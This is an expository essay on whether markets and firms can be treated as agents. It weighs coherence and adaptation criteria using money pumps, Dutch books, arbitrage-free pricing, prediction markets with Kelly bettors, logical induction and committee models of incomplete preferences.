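# Whether markets and firms are agents, judged by coherence and by adaptation

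## What it means to call a market or a firm an agent

A system of several decision-makers is a collective agent if an observer can describe the whole system as having beliefs and goals. Markets and corporations are the usual candidates. Journalists write that the market expects a rate cut, or that a company wants to enter a new country, and readers understand them. It is less clear whether such sentences describe a single agent or are shorthand for what many people believe and want.

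John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), recalls in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he co-wrote, that he began by asking what utility function the world's financial markets have. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and whoever has the function prefers outcomes with higher numbers. On a loose reading of some mathematical results called coherence theorems, either a system's behaviour maximizes some utility function or somebody can exploit the system. Financial markets are famously hard to exploit, so they should be maximizing some utility function, and anyone trying to understand them would want to know which one. In debates about AI, some people make a similar claim about corporations, that they are already superhuman optimizers, better at pursuing profit than any of their employees would be alone.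 Both lines of thought assume that a market or a firm can pursue a goal.

### Agents, preferences, markets and firms

An agent here is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. (Economists also use the word in a different sense, for someone hired to act on another's behalf, as a manager acts for shareholders.) An agent prefers B to A if it is willing to give up A for B, and it is indifferent if it is willing to swap in either direction when the swap is free. A system may also refuse both swaps and keep whichever thing it already has, a possibility Wentworth stressed in the earlier *Why Subagents?* (2019). Preferences with such gaps are incomplete. An ordinary utility function cannot directly represent a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. When outcomes are uncertain, a utility maximizer also needs probabilities, and it picks the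 action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

A market is a set of traders who exchange goods or assets at prices that their own offers help to set. A firm is harder to define. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, call it a legal fiction, meaning that the law treats it as an individual although it is only a set of contracts among employees, lenders, suppliers, customers and owners. They argue that a firm's "behaviour", like a market's, is the outcome of a process that brings many people's conflicting aims into balance. They remark that people seldom mistake the wheat market for a person but often make that mistake about organizations.

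Ronald Coase defined the firm differently in 1937, as the range of exchanges in which somebody's authority, instead of a price, decides where resources go. This gives the firm an inside, which is at least a candidate for the thing that acts. Jensen and Meckling see little sense in separating a firm's inside from its outside. Gindis, in *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling's Definition*, reads their definition as a response to the American politics of the early and mid-1970s, and follows the two economists as they brought it into the public debate over corporate responsibility. The definition leaves open whether a firm is an agent, because a web of contracts might still behave as one agent, much as a body of cells does.

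### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can work from its physics or, with an alarm clock, from what its maker designed it to do. One can also adopt the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity is an intentional system. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this is so "whatever its innards".

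Dennett saw that even a lectern can be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. He disqualifies the lectern because this description adds no predictive power. Everybody already knew that it would do nothing, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Attributing beliefs and desires to a stockbroker is useful because it captures a pattern that an observer who tracked only the physics would miss. Countless different finger movements and vocal vibrations would all count as ordering 500 shares of General Motors, and all would have about the same effect on the market.

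Philosophers disagree about extending this to groups. One common reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* discusses as instrumentalism, is that talk of what the Federal Reserve believes is a convenient fiction. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, side with Dennett and count a group as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed lets an observer predict them successfully. They also give a mathematical version of the lectern example. Every system maximizes a utility function that gives every outcome the same number, so calling something an agent with that utility function is never false and rules nothing out.

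### Two criteria

We therefore need a stricter test than whether one can tell a rational story about something, and the literature on markets and firms uses two different ones.

Under the coherence criterion, a system counts as an agent if its choices fit one utility function and one set of probabilities. The textbook example of failing this test is the money pump. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an academic prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, she pays the dean to swap it for C, then pays to swap C for B, and then pays to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same swaps again. No utility function fits her choices, since A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the argument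 to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes in 1955, whose Mr. S. had the same circular preferences among university posts.

By the adaptation criterion, agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes this definition and formalizes it with causal models. The paper introduces the idea with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because if the pipe were wider, the rock would be no different and water would run past it. The paper's example of an agent is a firm that sets a price to maximize profit. If customers became more or less sensitive to price, and the firm's managers knew it, they would probably set another price. The managers have to know because no system adapts to a change it can't detect, so failing to react to a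 secret change is little evidence that a system isn't an agent.

### Being inexploitable and taking sure gains

Coherence arguments about markets often conflate two requirements, one stronger than the other. A system is inexploitable if it never accepts a series of trades that guarantees it a loss. It takes sure gains if it never refuses a series of trades that is certain to leave it better off.

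*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), Nate Soares's reconstruction of an argument he had with Wentworth, gives a simple example. A system is offered one pepper for one of its mushrooms and, separately, two mushrooms for one of its peppers. If it accepts both offers, it gains one mushroom overall. If it refuses both, nobody has exploited it, but it has passed up a free mushroom. A rock is inexploitable in this sense because it never trades. Both men accept that inexploitability alone does not yield a utility function, and that the argument also needs the stronger demand that a system not pass up such free gains.

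In the dialogue, Wentworth argued that markets fail the stronger demand. Suppose Alice and Bob make up a market and receive two offers. Under the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. Under the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second, although accepting both would have left Alice with 2 more peppers and Bob where he started. Soares replied that sensible traders would accept both offers and share the peppers. This changed Wentworth's view, at least for markets of fairly intelligent traders, and the dispute is now about what agreements traders can actually make.

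### Why the criteria can disagree

An installed thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Its switching is consistent and fits a utility function that favours a comfortable room. If someone replaces the heater with a cooling machine, the thermostat still turns the machine on when the room is cold. It is therefore not an agent by the test of Kenton and colleagues, despite being consistent.

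The academic with three contracts is the opposite case. If she learns that the dean has changed the paperwork, so that signing for A now gets her the post that used to go with B, she will choose a different contract. She responds to consequences, but the dean can still take her money. The formal proof in *Discovering Agents* assumes that agents maximize expected utility, so its guarantee does not extend to her, though the paper's verbal criterion has no such restriction. Finding that nobody can exploit a market is therefore no evidence that the market adapts, and a firm that responds quickly to its customers may still make decisions that contradict one another.

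### Three questions to put to the evidence

By either criterion, whether a market or firm counts as an agent depends on three things that writers often leave unstated: what the unit is, what outcomes it chooses among, and whether the whole responds to consequences or only its members do.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on what we include in it. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, a company whose managers never alter a routine may look like the rock, while the company together with the shareholders who can dismiss those managers looks much more adaptive. A whole industry may adapt without any single company changing course, as unprofitable companies close and others copy the survivors.

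The list of outcomes has to be fixed in advance, because changing it can make incoherent behavior coherent. Someone who pays to go around a cycle may enjoy going around it. A commenter on *A confusion about preference orderings* points out that a person whose preferences are over whole histories, rather than over what they hold at each moment, can pay for every trip around the cycle and still be rational under the orthodox theory.

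A market's outcomes can be described by the total goods or by who holds them. In the dialogue, Alice's utility from p peppers and m mushrooms is log₁₀p + ½log₁₀m, and Bob's is ½log₁₀p + log₁₀m. At a price of 3 peppers per mushroom, Alice is content with six peppers per mushroom and Bob with one and a half. (The dialogue reverses these ratios, which makes its figures wrong but doesn't affect its point.) Suppose someone offers the market 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, her utility rises from 7.23 to 7.26 and the deal goes through. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, his utility would fall from 6.54 to 6.48, so he declines. An observer who watched only the price would see the same market give opposite answers to the same offer. Soares responds that this observer is using the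 wrong outcomes, because a market could reasonably rank "Alice gains peppers" differently from "Bob gains peppers". That removes this inconsistency, but it doesn't help with the pair of offers that Alice and Bob blocked, because those offers already specify who gets what.

When bad weather ruins a harvest, each trader revises her offers and the price moves, but this movement alone does not show that the market had a goal which the new price serves. A whole can also have a goal that none of its parts has. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a common design of learning program with two components, an actor that selects whatever a critic scores highest and a critic whose only goal is to predict the reward accurately. Neither component has the reward itself as its objective, but the pair, modelled as one agent, maximizes it.

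### What proofs, experiments and records can establish

What a proof shows depends heavily on its assumptions, as Wentworth's change of mind illustrates. In *Why Subagents?* he argued that a market of utility maximizers has no utility function of its own. He withdrew the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* because his earlier model let traders swap goods but not sign contracts with each other. *Why Not Subagents?* also lists weak points in its new argument, including the assumption that the parties agree about which offers are likely to come.

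The voting rule can determine whether a country looks like one agent, at least in a simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues. In it, 1,000 citizens in five countries voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed individual citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and checked whether a model that treats each country as a single agent could predict the new pollution levels. Under a voting rule in which citizens pay for the effect of their votes on others, the model's error was 95.0% lower than that of a baseline that predicted no change. When the median vote decided, it was 88.6% lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. The researchers assumed that the citizens were in equilibrium and built the example for simplicity over realism.

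Evidence about what actual markets and firms do comes only from records, which lack controls. A company that cuts its price after its customers' tastes shift may have acquired a new rival and a new chief executive in the same quarter, which makes it hard to identify the cause of the cut. Records are also incomplete in a way that matters for the coherence criterion, because a ledger of completed trades includes the bad deals a market accepted but omits the good ones it turned down. Near the end of the dialogue, Soares concedes to Wentworth that many present-day optimizers are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. Neither man offers data, and testing the claim would require records of declined trades as well as completed ones.

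## Proofs about prices as coherent beliefs

Suppose a market offers two contracts on tomorrow's weather. One pays 1 dollar if it rains and costs 55 cents. The other pays 1 dollar if it stays dry and costs 40 cents. Anyone who buys both spends 95 cents and collects 1 dollar whatever happens, a certain gain of 5 cents. Economists call a riskless profit of this kind arbitrage. If the two prices came to more than 1 dollar, a trader could profit just as safely by selling both contracts, so only prices that add up to exactly 1 dollar leave no sure profit in either direction. An observer can then read them as probabilities, with 55 cents for rain and 45 cents for dry weather standing for a 55% chance of rain. (This ignores fees and interest. If the dollar arrived only after a year, 5 cents on 95 would be a return of about 5.3%, which is no bargain when a savings account pays the same.)

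The people who sell the rain contract at 55 cents and the dry contract at 40 may each have consistent beliefs. Suppose one seller thinks the chance of rain is 50%, so she expects to gain 5 cents on average by selling the rain contract at 55. The other thinks it is 65%, which makes the dry contract worth 35 cents to him, so he also expects to gain 5 cents by selling at 40. Together they have taken in 95 cents and owe 1 dollar. The two prices are inconsistent with each other, though neither seller's beliefs are, and the inconsistency disappears once enough traders have bought both contracts and pushed the prices up. Whether the market loses money depends on who counts as part of it. The two sellers together lose 5 cents to the trader who buys both contracts, so a market that includes all three loses nothing.

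### From one person's bets to a market's prices

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used the same reasoning in 1937 about a single person's beliefs. He defined how strongly someone believes a claim as the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 dollar if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that guarantees her a loss. Suppose she prices light rain at 20 cents, heavy rain at 30 cents, and rain of either kind at 40 cents. A bookmaker sells her the two separate bets for 50 cents and buys the combined bet from her for 40. If it rains, she wins 1 dollar on one of the separate bets and owes 1 dollar on the combined bet, and if it stays dry nobody owes anything, so she loses 10 cents either way.

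The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem that if someone's betting prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. The axioms require that every probability lies between 0 and 1, that anything certain has probability 1, and that the probabilities of incompatible events add up. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to either side.

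Philosophers have objected that a person with incoherent beliefs can avoid any loss by refusing to bet. This objection is weaker against a market, because somebody has to honour the posted prices, at least for a limited quantity. The harder question for markets is whether a coherent price is a belief.

### State prices mix probability with attitude to risk

Financial assets change hands many times before they pay out, so a theory of market prices has to cover trading over time. The standard result is the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, which goes back to Harrison and Kreps's *Martingales and arbitrage in multiperiod securities markets* (1979). It uses martingales, which the finance scholar Darrell Duffie describes as processes whose value at any time is an unbiased predictor of their value later. Under conditions that Schachermayer and others have worked to make precise, a market has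 no arbitrage exactly when there is some set of probabilities under which every price, adjusted for interest, is a martingale. These probabilities must agree with the real ones about which events are possible, but can differ on how likely those events are.

The probabilities implied by prices can be far from the actual chances. Suppose a share costs 100 dollars today and will be worth either 120 or 90 tomorrow, and traders can borrow overnight without interest. Today's price equals tomorrow's average only if the probability of a rise is 1/3, since a third of 120 plus two thirds of 90 is 100. A contract that pays 1 dollar if the share rises must therefore cost 33⅓ cents. A trader can get the same payoffs for that amount by borrowing 3 dollars and buying one thirtieth of a share. If the share rises, the holding is worth 4 dollars and leaves 1 dollar after the loan is repaid. If it falls, the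 holding is worth 3 dollars and leaves nothing. If the contract had any other price, a trader could buy the cheaper of the contract and the portfolio, sell the more expensive one, and keep the difference. This argument doesn't use the actual chance of a rise, which could be 60%. In that case the share gains 8 dollars on average, which its owners earn for bearing the risk.

A state price is the price of a contract that pays 1 dollar in one particular state of the world and nothing in any other. It depends on how likely the state is and on how much people would value an extra dollar there. Suppose everyone agrees that next year will bring either a boom or a recession, with equal probability. Each person will have 120,000 dollars to spend in the boom and 80,000 in the recession, and each has logarithmic utility, so an extra dollar is worth 1.5 times as much in the recession. Ignoring interest,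 the recession contract then costs 60 cents and the boom contract 40. These prices allow no arbitrage, but reading them as beliefs would put the chance of a recession at 60%, when every trader believes it is 50%.

Buyers of the recession contract lose 10 cents on average and buy it anyway, as people buy fire insurance. Eugene Fama (1970) points out in *Efficient Capital Markets* that investors may likewise hold an ordinary security at an expected loss if it tends to rise when the rest of the market falls, because it is so useful for reducing risk. Someone who sees only the prices can't tell this market from one whose traders are indifferent to risk and believe the chance of recession is 60%.

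The absence of arbitrage guarantees that at least one coherent set of probabilities fits the prices, but there may be many. If the share in the earlier example could also stay at 100, the martingale condition would require only that a fall be twice as likely as a rise, so the probability of a rise could be anything between 0 and 1/3.

### Coherent prices can still be badly informed

In a market on the toss of a fair coin, a contract that pays 1 dollar on heads might cost 90 cents, and one that pays 1 dollar on tails might cost 10. Nobody can make a riskless profit, because the prices add up to 1 dollar. But anyone who knows that the coin is fair can buy tails and gain 40 cents on average. The absence of arbitrage rules out contradictions among prices, but informational efficiency also requires prices to reflect what people could know about the coin.

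Fama gave this claim its standard form, that prices "fully reflect" available information, but added that this phrase is too general to test. A test also needs a theory of what return investors require for each kind of risk. Given such a theory, efficiency means that no trading rule based on the available information can be expected to earn more than the required return. If a rule does earn more, either prices don't fully reflect the information or the theory gives the wrong required return. Fama sorted tests by the information they cover: past prices only (the weak form), everything public (the semi-strong form), or also what insiders and other privileged groups know (the strong form). He noted that efficiency would clearly hold if trading were free, everyone had all the information at no cost, and everyone agreed on its implications, though he thought a market might be efficient without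 these conditions.

Competition among traders is supposed to make prices reflect information. Traders who see a sign of higher future value buy until the price fully reflects it, as Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains. But finding such signs costs money. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) asked why anyone would pay for information that prices already contained.

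In their model, the return on a risky asset has two parts, one that a trader can learn by paying a fee and one that nobody can learn. Traders who don't pay see only the price. They know from experience how prices and returns are related, so they can infer some of what the informed traders know. They can't infer all of it because the supply of the asset also varies at random (the "noise" in the model), so a high price may mean either good news or few units for sale.

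If there is no noise and some traders pay the fee, their trading moves the price until it reveals everything they have learned. Each of them could then do just as well by watching the price without paying, so nobody pays. But if nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and a trader would gain by paying as long as the fee is low enough. No number of informed traders is stable, so the market has no competitive equilibrium.

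With noise there is an equilibrium, in which traders buy information until the informed and the uninformed do equally well after the fee. Grossman and Stiglitz calculate how informative the price is at that point. If some traders pay and others don't, the squared correlation between the price and the information for sale is

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where c is the fee, a measures aversion to risk, and n is the variance of the learnable part of the return divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. With n = 3 and ac = 0.2, the result is about 0.84. If the fee rises until ac = 0.5, it drops to about 0.43. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. More noise makes information more profitable and draws in more informed traders, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

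The calculation assumes a particular utility function and normally distributed returns, and Grossman and Stiglitz say they could not prove their conjectures in general. They wanted to redefine market efficiency rather than destroy it. When information is very cheap, prices in their model reveal nearly all of it, though traders then agree so closely that they have little reason to trade. But if a market has beliefs and information is costly, those beliefs must reflect somewhat less than its best-informed members know, because otherwise nobody would pay to become well informed.

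### Traders' wealth as a Bayesian prior

A price can also learn when no trader does. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a betting market in which each trader maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth, a strategy known as Kelly betting. A contract costs m dollars and pays 1 dollar if an event occurs. A trader who believes the event has probability p spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on the contract if p is higher than m, or (m − p)/m on the opposite contract if p is lower. Purchases on the two sides balance when the price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

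Suppose two traders, Ann and Ben, have 66 dollars each. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 60% and Ben thinks it is 30%, so a rain contract costs 45 cents. Ann spends 3/11 of her wealth, 18 dollars, on 40 rain contracts. Ben spends a third of his, 22 dollars, on 40 dry contracts at 55 cents. If it rains, Ann's contracts pay 40 dollars, and she finishes with 88 dollars to Ben's 44. She now has 2/3 of the total wealth and he has 1/3. Neither has changed their mind, but the next time they bet on a similar day, the price will be two thirds of 60% plus one third of 30%, which is 50%. If it had stayed dry, Ann would have had 48 dollars and Ben 84, and the next price would have been about 41%.

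This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence. Suppose a single forecaster thinks that either Ann or Ben has the right probability and gives each a prior chance of 1/2. After it rains, she multiplies Ann's 1/2 by 0.6 and Ben's by 0.3, then divides both results by their sum, 0.45. She now gives Ann 2/3 and Ben 1/3, which match their shares of the wealth. The wealth traders bring to the market acts as the prior, whether they earned it by good forecasting or inherited it.

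Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that the price can never do much worse than the best trader. They score forecasts by log loss, the sum over all rounds of the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a lower score is better. If the market's total loss is L, a trader's is Lᵢ, and her initial share of the wealth is wᵢ, then her final share is wᵢ multiplied by e^(L − Lᵢ). No share can exceed 1, so L is at most Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ). In Ann and Ben's market, the price's loss can exceed the better trader's by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, no matter how many days they bet or what the weather does. With 100 equally rich traders, the limit is about 4.6.

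They simulated a market of 100 such traders with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs about an event whose true probability was 50%. After 15 rounds the event had happened 10 times, and wealth was concentrated around traders who believed the probability was about two thirds, almost exactly as Bayes' rule predicts. Over 150 rounds the price closely followed the observed frequency.

The result depends on how people bet. When the simulated traders staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed volatile and behaved as if older outcomes gradually counted for less. Traders with constant absolute risk aversion produce a weighted geometric average of beliefs instead of an arithmetic one. Full Kelly traders also ignore what they might learn from the price about other people's information, which the uninformed traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model rely on. If everyone were rational and knew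 that everyone else was, the price would be at least as informative as anyone's own belief and there would be no reason to bet. Beygelzimer and colleagues acknowledge this and observe that people trade anyway.

### Logical induction

De Finetti's standard is too strict for anyone with limited time to think. Suppose someone has to quote a price for a bet that pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Mathematics fixes the answer, so any price strictly between $0 and $1 exposes her to a sure loss against someone who has calculated the digit. But until she has calculated it herself, about 10 cents seems the sensible price.

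*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) relaxes the standard by limiting who may trade. Each sentence of a formal language has a share worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true, and a reasoner's probabilities are the share prices, which she revises every day. A slow process of deduction publishes theorems over time. Traders see the prices and place orders. On any day, a trader's possible gains and losses are those that the theorems published so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit her prices. Polynomial time means, roughly, that the computing a trader needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

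If "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Once a proof appeared, each further share would earn a guaranteed 50 cents, so the trader's total gain would be unlimited. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose that at least one of two sentences must be true, but no proof can settle which, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost 5 dollars in total and are worth at least 10, much like the pair of weather contracts we began with.

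Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such prices. They combine the possible traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and look for prices at which it neither buys nor sells. Such prices might not exist if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise trades at every price. The proof therefore requires orders to change continuously with prices, so that a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

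Many features of good reasoning follow from this one condition. Each price converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. If a quick procedure generates a series of theorems that take ever longer to prove, the program learns to give them high prices long before anyone can check them. However, these guarantees concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their program as impractical and wasteful of resources.

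The prices are also only as good as the traders who try to exploit them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on logical induction, notes that the choice of polynomial time as the limit on traders is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit gives a faster program with cruder beliefs. Similarly, prices in real markets are free of contradictions only to the extent that somebody has the money and skill to profit from any that appear.

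### Probabilities without a goal

These proofs don't give a market preferences, which it would need in order to choose actions. Whether to carry an umbrella, for example, depends on how much a person minds getting wet as well as on the forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their program "is not a decision-making algorithm". State prices do partly reflect what people want, since the recession contract costs more because people expect to be short of money. But those wants belong to the traders, and no one can tell from the prices how much of the 60 cents comes from fear and how much from belief.

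Ann and Ben each want to become richer, but their market as a whole cannot have that goal, because together they own 132 dollars before and after the bet, whether or not it rains. Their price becomes more accurate over time although neither of them is trying to make it so, and the proof of this does not assume that the market as a whole prefers accuracy. A market without arbitrage therefore has, at most, the set of probabilities that the coherence criterion requires, but not the utility function. As for adaptation, the price responds to the weather but does not affect it, so the betting market does not show what would happen if its prices began to affect the outcome.

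## Proofs about preferences under unanimity and majority rule

If prices supply something like a market's beliefs, its preferences must show in the trades it accepts and refuses, which depend on how its members' preferences combine. Any party to a market trade can refuse it, whereas a company's board usually decides by majority vote. Either rule can keep a group from having a single utility function, because requiring everyone's consent may leave some options unranked, and majority voting may lead the group to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

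### The pizza committee

*Why Subagents?* describes a two-member committee choosing a pizza. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, the other cares only about getting mushrooms, and either can veto a change. The committee will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for a pizza with both. But if it has a pepperoni pizza and is offered a mushroom pizza, or the reverse, it keeps the one it has.

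These preferences contain no cycle, so nobody can charge the committee for a series of swaps that returns it to the pizza it started with. Wentworth counts preferences as consistent if they pass this test. One can also number the pizzas so that every swap the committee accepts leads to a higher number. For example, cheese could be 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3. Wentworth calls such a numbering a weak utility function. But 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom would work just as well, and either choice suggests a preference between the two that the committee doesn't have.

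His solution gives each pizza one number per committee member, and the committee accepts a change only if nobody's number falls. A large enough committee of this kind can reproduce any acyclic preferences over a finite list of options. The number of members needed is what mathematicians call the order dimension, the smallest number of complete rankings that all agree on exactly those pairs the system itself ranks. For the four pizzas it is two. One member can rank them, from worst to best, as cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both, and the other as cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both. They disagree only about pepperoni against mushroom.

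Adding olives raises the order dimension to three. Suppose a system always accepts an extra topping and never gives one up. It then has no preference between pepperoni alone and mushrooms with olives, so at least one member must rank pepperoni above that combination. Likewise, someone must rank mushrooms above pepperoni with olives, and someone must rank olives above pepperoni with mushrooms. No member can hold two of these rankings. A member who ranked pepperoni above mushrooms with olives would also rank it above mushrooms alone, since every member likes extra toppings. If she also ranked mushrooms above pepperoni with olives, she would likewise rank mushrooms above pepperoni alone, a contradiction. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

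Economists had studied preferences with gaps long before this, mostly for risky choices. The standard theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, assumes that an agent can compare any two lotteries, and derives a single utility function whose average the agent maximizes. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) built a parallel theory without that assumption. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the theorems was false as stated but holds under stronger conditions.

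The result closest to the pizza committee comes from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. They keep the other standard axioms, including independence, which requires that someone who prefers pepperoni to cheese also prefer a coin toss between pepperoni and a salad to one between cheese and the same salad. They prove that some set of utility functions then represents the preferences, meaning that the system finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an average. The proof covers any finite list of prizes and many infinite ones, but only lotteries with known odds. Wentworth conjectured more broadly that a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers can represent any inexploitable system under uncertainty, even one with path-dependent preferences. In 2019 he called this a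 wide-open problem.

### A committee on paper and a committee in the room

These theorems prove that a system behaves as a committee would, but not that it contains one. A single diner might refuse to swap pepperoni for mushrooms, or mushrooms for pepperoni, because she has never compared them and would rather keep what she has. Her swaps look exactly like the committee's, and the same two rankings represent them, though she is only one person. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, lists several possible sources of incomplete preferences: people may be unsure of their own tastes, they may have several conflicting rationales, or a planner may have worked out only part of what they want.

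The number of rankings needn't match the number of members either. If the pizza committee had fifty people, half wanting pepperoni and half mushrooms, the order dimension would still be two. An observer would need more than a record of swaps to tell the diner from the committee. For example, tasting a slice of each pizza might settle the diner's mind but would do nothing for the committee, while a payment from one member to another might break the committee's deadlock.

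The members of a market certainly exist, but they don't have quite the veto that the model gives them. In *Why Subagents?* a market takes a trade if it leaves no member worse off. Suppose a grower plans to sell her mushrooms to a neighbour for one and a half peppers each, and then a stranger offers the neighbour mushrooms for one pepper each. If the neighbour accepts, the grower is worse off, but she can't veto the deal. Traders can veto only the deals they are party to, so the committee model fits best when the members have finished trading with one another and only outsiders are making offers.

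### Alice and Bob with different shares of the wealth

Wentworth applied the committee model to markets because of path dependence. His example is someone who prefers New York to Boston when she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York when she has come from Philadelphia. Her preferences look contradictory until we treat "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" as different states. In a market, the distribution of wealth corresponds to her route. Traders don't spontaneously give their wealth to one another, so a market, like the committee with its pizza, stays with the distribution it has.

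Alice and Bob's market makes this concrete. With the tastes they have in Soares's dialogue, Alice spends 2/3 of her wealth on peppers and 1/3 on mushrooms, and Bob does the reverse. Together they hold 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. If Alice owns a share *a* of the wealth, the fraction of it that the two of them want to hold in mushrooms is

a/3 + 2(1 − a)/3 = (2 − a)/3,

and the fraction they want to hold in peppers is (1 + a)/3. There are as many mushrooms as peppers, so a mushroom must cost (2 − a)/(1 + a) peppers.

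When Alice owns 20% of the wealth, a mushroom costs 1.5 peppers. When she owns 80%, it costs 2/3 of a pepper. If an outsider offers to swap small amounts of the two goods one for one, the market buys mushrooms when Bob is richer, since it gets for 1 pepper what its members value at 1.5, and sells them when Alice is richer. No utility function of the total goods fits both choices, because it would have to rank 99 peppers and 101 mushrooms above 100 of each in the first case but not in the second.

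Both markets could have started from the same one. Suppose Alice and Bob start equally rich, with 43 peppers and 43 mushrooms between them, and then one of their gardens yields another 57 of each. Alice ends up with about 20% of the wealth if the garden is Bob's and about 80% if it is hers. An observer who sees only the totals sees the same history in both cases.

The contradiction disappears if the observer also records who owns what, as Soares recommended. A gap in the preferences remains, because Alice won't agree to move from the distribution in which she is rich to the one in which Bob is, and Bob won't agree to the reverse. This assumes that they can't sign contracts in advance about who will get the windfall. Such contracts might remove the gap.

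### Total demand can take almost any shape

The market's behaviour was easy to calculate with only two traders and simple tastes. In the 1970s three economists asked what can be said about total demand in general if we know only that each consumer maximizes a utility function. They worked with excess demand, which is the amount of a good people want to have at given prices minus the amount they already own. A market is in equilibrium when excess demand is zero for every good.

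Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, proved that within some range of prices the excess demand for a good can follow any polynomial. Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu strengthened the result in 1974. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, gives Debreu's version. Three properties carry over from individuals to the market. Excess demand changes continuously with prices, its total value is zero because people spend what they have, and it depends only on relative prices. Any function with these properties is the excess demand of some economy of well-behaved consumers at all prices above an arbitrarily small minimum.

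The three do not include consistency of choice. If a textbook consumer picks one basket of goods when she could afford a second, she won't pick the second when she can still afford the first. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference, and a market can violate it. Suppose Carol grows 60 peppers and always eats two peppers with each mushroom, while Dan grows 60 mushrooms and always eats two mushrooms with each pepper. They can trade with the outside world at whatever price it sets.

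| Price of a mushroom | Carol eats | Dan eats | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pepper | 40 peppers, 20 mushrooms | 20 peppers, 40 mushrooms | 60 peppers, 60 mushrooms |
| 2 peppers | 30 peppers, 15 mushrooms | 24 peppers, 48 mushrooms | 54 peppers, 63 mushrooms |

At the lower price, Carol and Dan together took 60 peppers and 60 mushrooms, although 54 peppers and 63 mushrooms would have cost only 117 peppers out of their budget of 120. At the higher price, they took 54 peppers and 63 mushrooms, although they could have kept their harvest of 60 of each. They eat more mushrooms when mushrooms are more expensive because the higher price makes Dan, who likes mushrooms, richer and Carol poorer.

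No single utility function over the totals fits these choices, so the pair fails the coherence criterion, but an outsider can't make money from the pair. If the price falls back to 1 after Carol and Dan have traded at 2, neither wants to trade again, because each already has the two foods in the right proportions. Carol would like her 40 peppers and 20 mushrooms, but Dan won't give them to her.

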